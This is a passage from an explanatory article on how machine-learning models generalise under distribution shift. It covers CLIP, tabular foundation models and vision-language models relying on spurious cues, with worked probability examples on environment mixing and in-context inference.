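Variety helped even when the training data contained no sketches, which is evidence for breadth. But adding sketches of classes that were possible answers but not the test classes slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that when every training sketch shows one of certain classes, the model learns a shortcut and treats the sketch style as evidence for those classes. The style plays the same role as the hospital token. Sketches of classes outside the list of answers can't create that shortcut,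 and adding them raised accuracy. For quick drawings, no training mixture worked without examples of the test classes.

Radford and colleagues had already reported the same limit in 2021. CLIP recognized only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than logistic regression on the raw pixels, and the researchers found almost no similar images among the 400 million in its training set. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix brittle generalization and instead depends on a training set large enough to cover everything.

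### Newer models

Tabular foundation models apply a similar idea to tables. Developers pretrain a network on many tables, often synthetic ones. The user then gives the network labelled rows from a new table as context, and it predicts the outcomes of other rows without changing its weights.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on predicting voting, lead in children's blood and repayment of home loans. The first two are also among Nastl and Hardt's tasks. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 from source to target, with the largest drop for lead, where the target is poorer families. Models that did better in the source tended to do better in the target. The paper includes no conventional models for comparison, so it doesn't show whether pretraining made the drops smaller. The labelled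 rows given to the models as context all came from the source, so they contained no information about how the target differed.

*Beyond IID* (2026) compares three tabular foundation models with eight conventional models on 142 datasets. The foundation models were best on small datasets and on random splits, and they stayed competitive when the test cases came from a later period. They did worse than the conventional models when the test cases came from new groups, such as a hospital or country absent from the training data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) finds that two recent models' performance losses on 14 shifted datasets range from negligible to catastrophic, and proposes a way to detect the harmful shifts.

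Models that combine images and language also follow spurious cues. *PragMatch* (2026) tests whether they can tell a meaningful clash between an image and its text, as in irony, from a plain mismatch. With step-by-step reasoning, InternVL2.5-8B recognized 39.9% of mismatches, but only 26.1% after the researchers added misleading cues, such as a change in wording or text inside the image. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was below chance even before the cues were added. Without step-by-step reasoning, it called nearly everything a mismatch, and its score fell only from 98.0% to 91.8%. More tellingly, all but one of the models did better when they couldn't see the image.

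Objects that often appear together cause similar errors. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) links such co-occurrence to models reporting objects that aren't in the picture. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may rely on the background even when it contradicts the object. Such errors are also hard to look for in a general-purpose model because, as *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out, most detection methods search for data on which a model does badly at one defined task.

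InternVL2.5-8B is a small open model, and none of these results covers the largest current systems. The results show that broad pretraining doesn't reliably stop models from relying on spurious cues, but they don't measure how often the best models still do.

### What breadth adds to the source data

Broad data can make a target predictor identifiable when narrow data can't, most simply by including feature values that the narrow data lacked, like the red lamp that never appeared in the engineer's log. Much of CLIP's advantage on renditions seems to come from this. Once the training data contain sketches of bananas, P(banana given sketch) can be estimated from them.

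Broad data also supply more environments. On the coloured digits, colour matched the label 85% of the time in training and shape 75%, so ordinary training followed the colour. Now suppose that a fraction w of the training images comes from an environment like the test, where colour is right only 10% of the time. In the pooled data, colour is then right with probability

0.85 · (1 − w) + 0.10 · w = 0.85 − 0.75w,

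which is below 75% once w exceeds 2/15, or about 13%. From then on, the most accurate rule for the pooled data follows the shape, and ordinary training can find it without any penalty for instability. With only 5% of such images, colour is still right 81% of the time, and the model still follows it. An unusual environment therefore has to be common enough in the data to matter, as well as present.

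This calculation assumes that a single image doesn't reveal its environment. If the reversed images all had a black frame, the best rule would follow the colour on images without a frame and do the opposite on images with one. This rule would be right at least 85% of the time on both kinds of image, which is better than using shape. But it would fail in a new environment where the frame didn't mark the reversed images.

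### Inferring the environment from examples

A model can also infer the environment from several cases at once. Suppose X and Y are binary, and they agree 90% of the time in one environment and 10% of the time in another. Half the training data come from each environment. In the pooled data, X alone is useless for predicting Y, and every rule based on it is wrong half the time.

Now a user puts three labelled examples from the current environment into the prompt, and X and Y agree in all of them. This happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 in the first environment and 0.1³ = 0.001 in the other, so the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the first. The probability that X and Y agree in the next case is

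(729 · 0.9 + 1 · 0.1)/730 = 89.9%,

almost the same as if the user had named the environment. If one of the three examples disagrees, the odds are still 9 to 1. Averaged over all the examples that could turn up, the error is 12.2%, compared with 10% for a model that knows the environment.

This is consistent with the argument about the two lamps, because the examples are labelled target data, like the five records that let the engineer choose the right rule after the change. Pretraining provides the list of possible environments and how common each one is, and the examples are used to choose one from the list. If the list also contained an equally common environment in which X and Y are unrelated, the odds in favour of the first environment over that one would be only 5.8 to 1 after three agreeing examples. If the true environment isn't on the list, the calculation can give a high probability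 to a wrong one.

Real models may not calculate this way. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that tabular models mostly find similar rows in the context and combine their labels. They pretrained 88 models on one table each, and some did well on unrelated tables, which is hard to explain if the models can only choose among possibilities seen in pretraining. They also gave each model test rows that were exact copies of labelled rows in its context. The models best at recovering those labels were generally also the best at ordinary prediction, with a correlation of 0.89. Shaheen and colleagues allow that models with broader pretraining may do something closer to Bayesian inference.

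If all three examples in the prompt have X = 1 and Y = 1 and the next case has X = 0, a model that infers the environment predicts Y = 0 and is right about 90% of the time, while one that copies the label of the most similar example predicts Y = 1 and is right only about 10% of the time.

### Changes that leave no trace in the input

None of this helps when a relation changes after the data were collected but the input looks the same as before. For example, East hospital's round tokens make its images look just like North's, and a fixed model makes the same prediction for the same image. Images from a thousand other hospitals wouldn't change that, and neither would a larger network. Without information from East, the only remedy is still to ignore the token.

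However, a model may be able to adapt if its input contains evidence of the change. If the prompt mentions that an electrician has fitted an inverter to lamp X, a language model trained on text about wiring might infer the effect, provided it also has information about which lamp drives the other. It would then be in the same position as Richens and Everitt's agents, which are told which intervention is in force. Broad training data may help here in a different way, because web text contains a good deal of causal knowledge. A date in the prompt is much less useful, since it shows that time has passed but not what has changed. If nobody has noticed the change, the model needs outcomes recorded after it.
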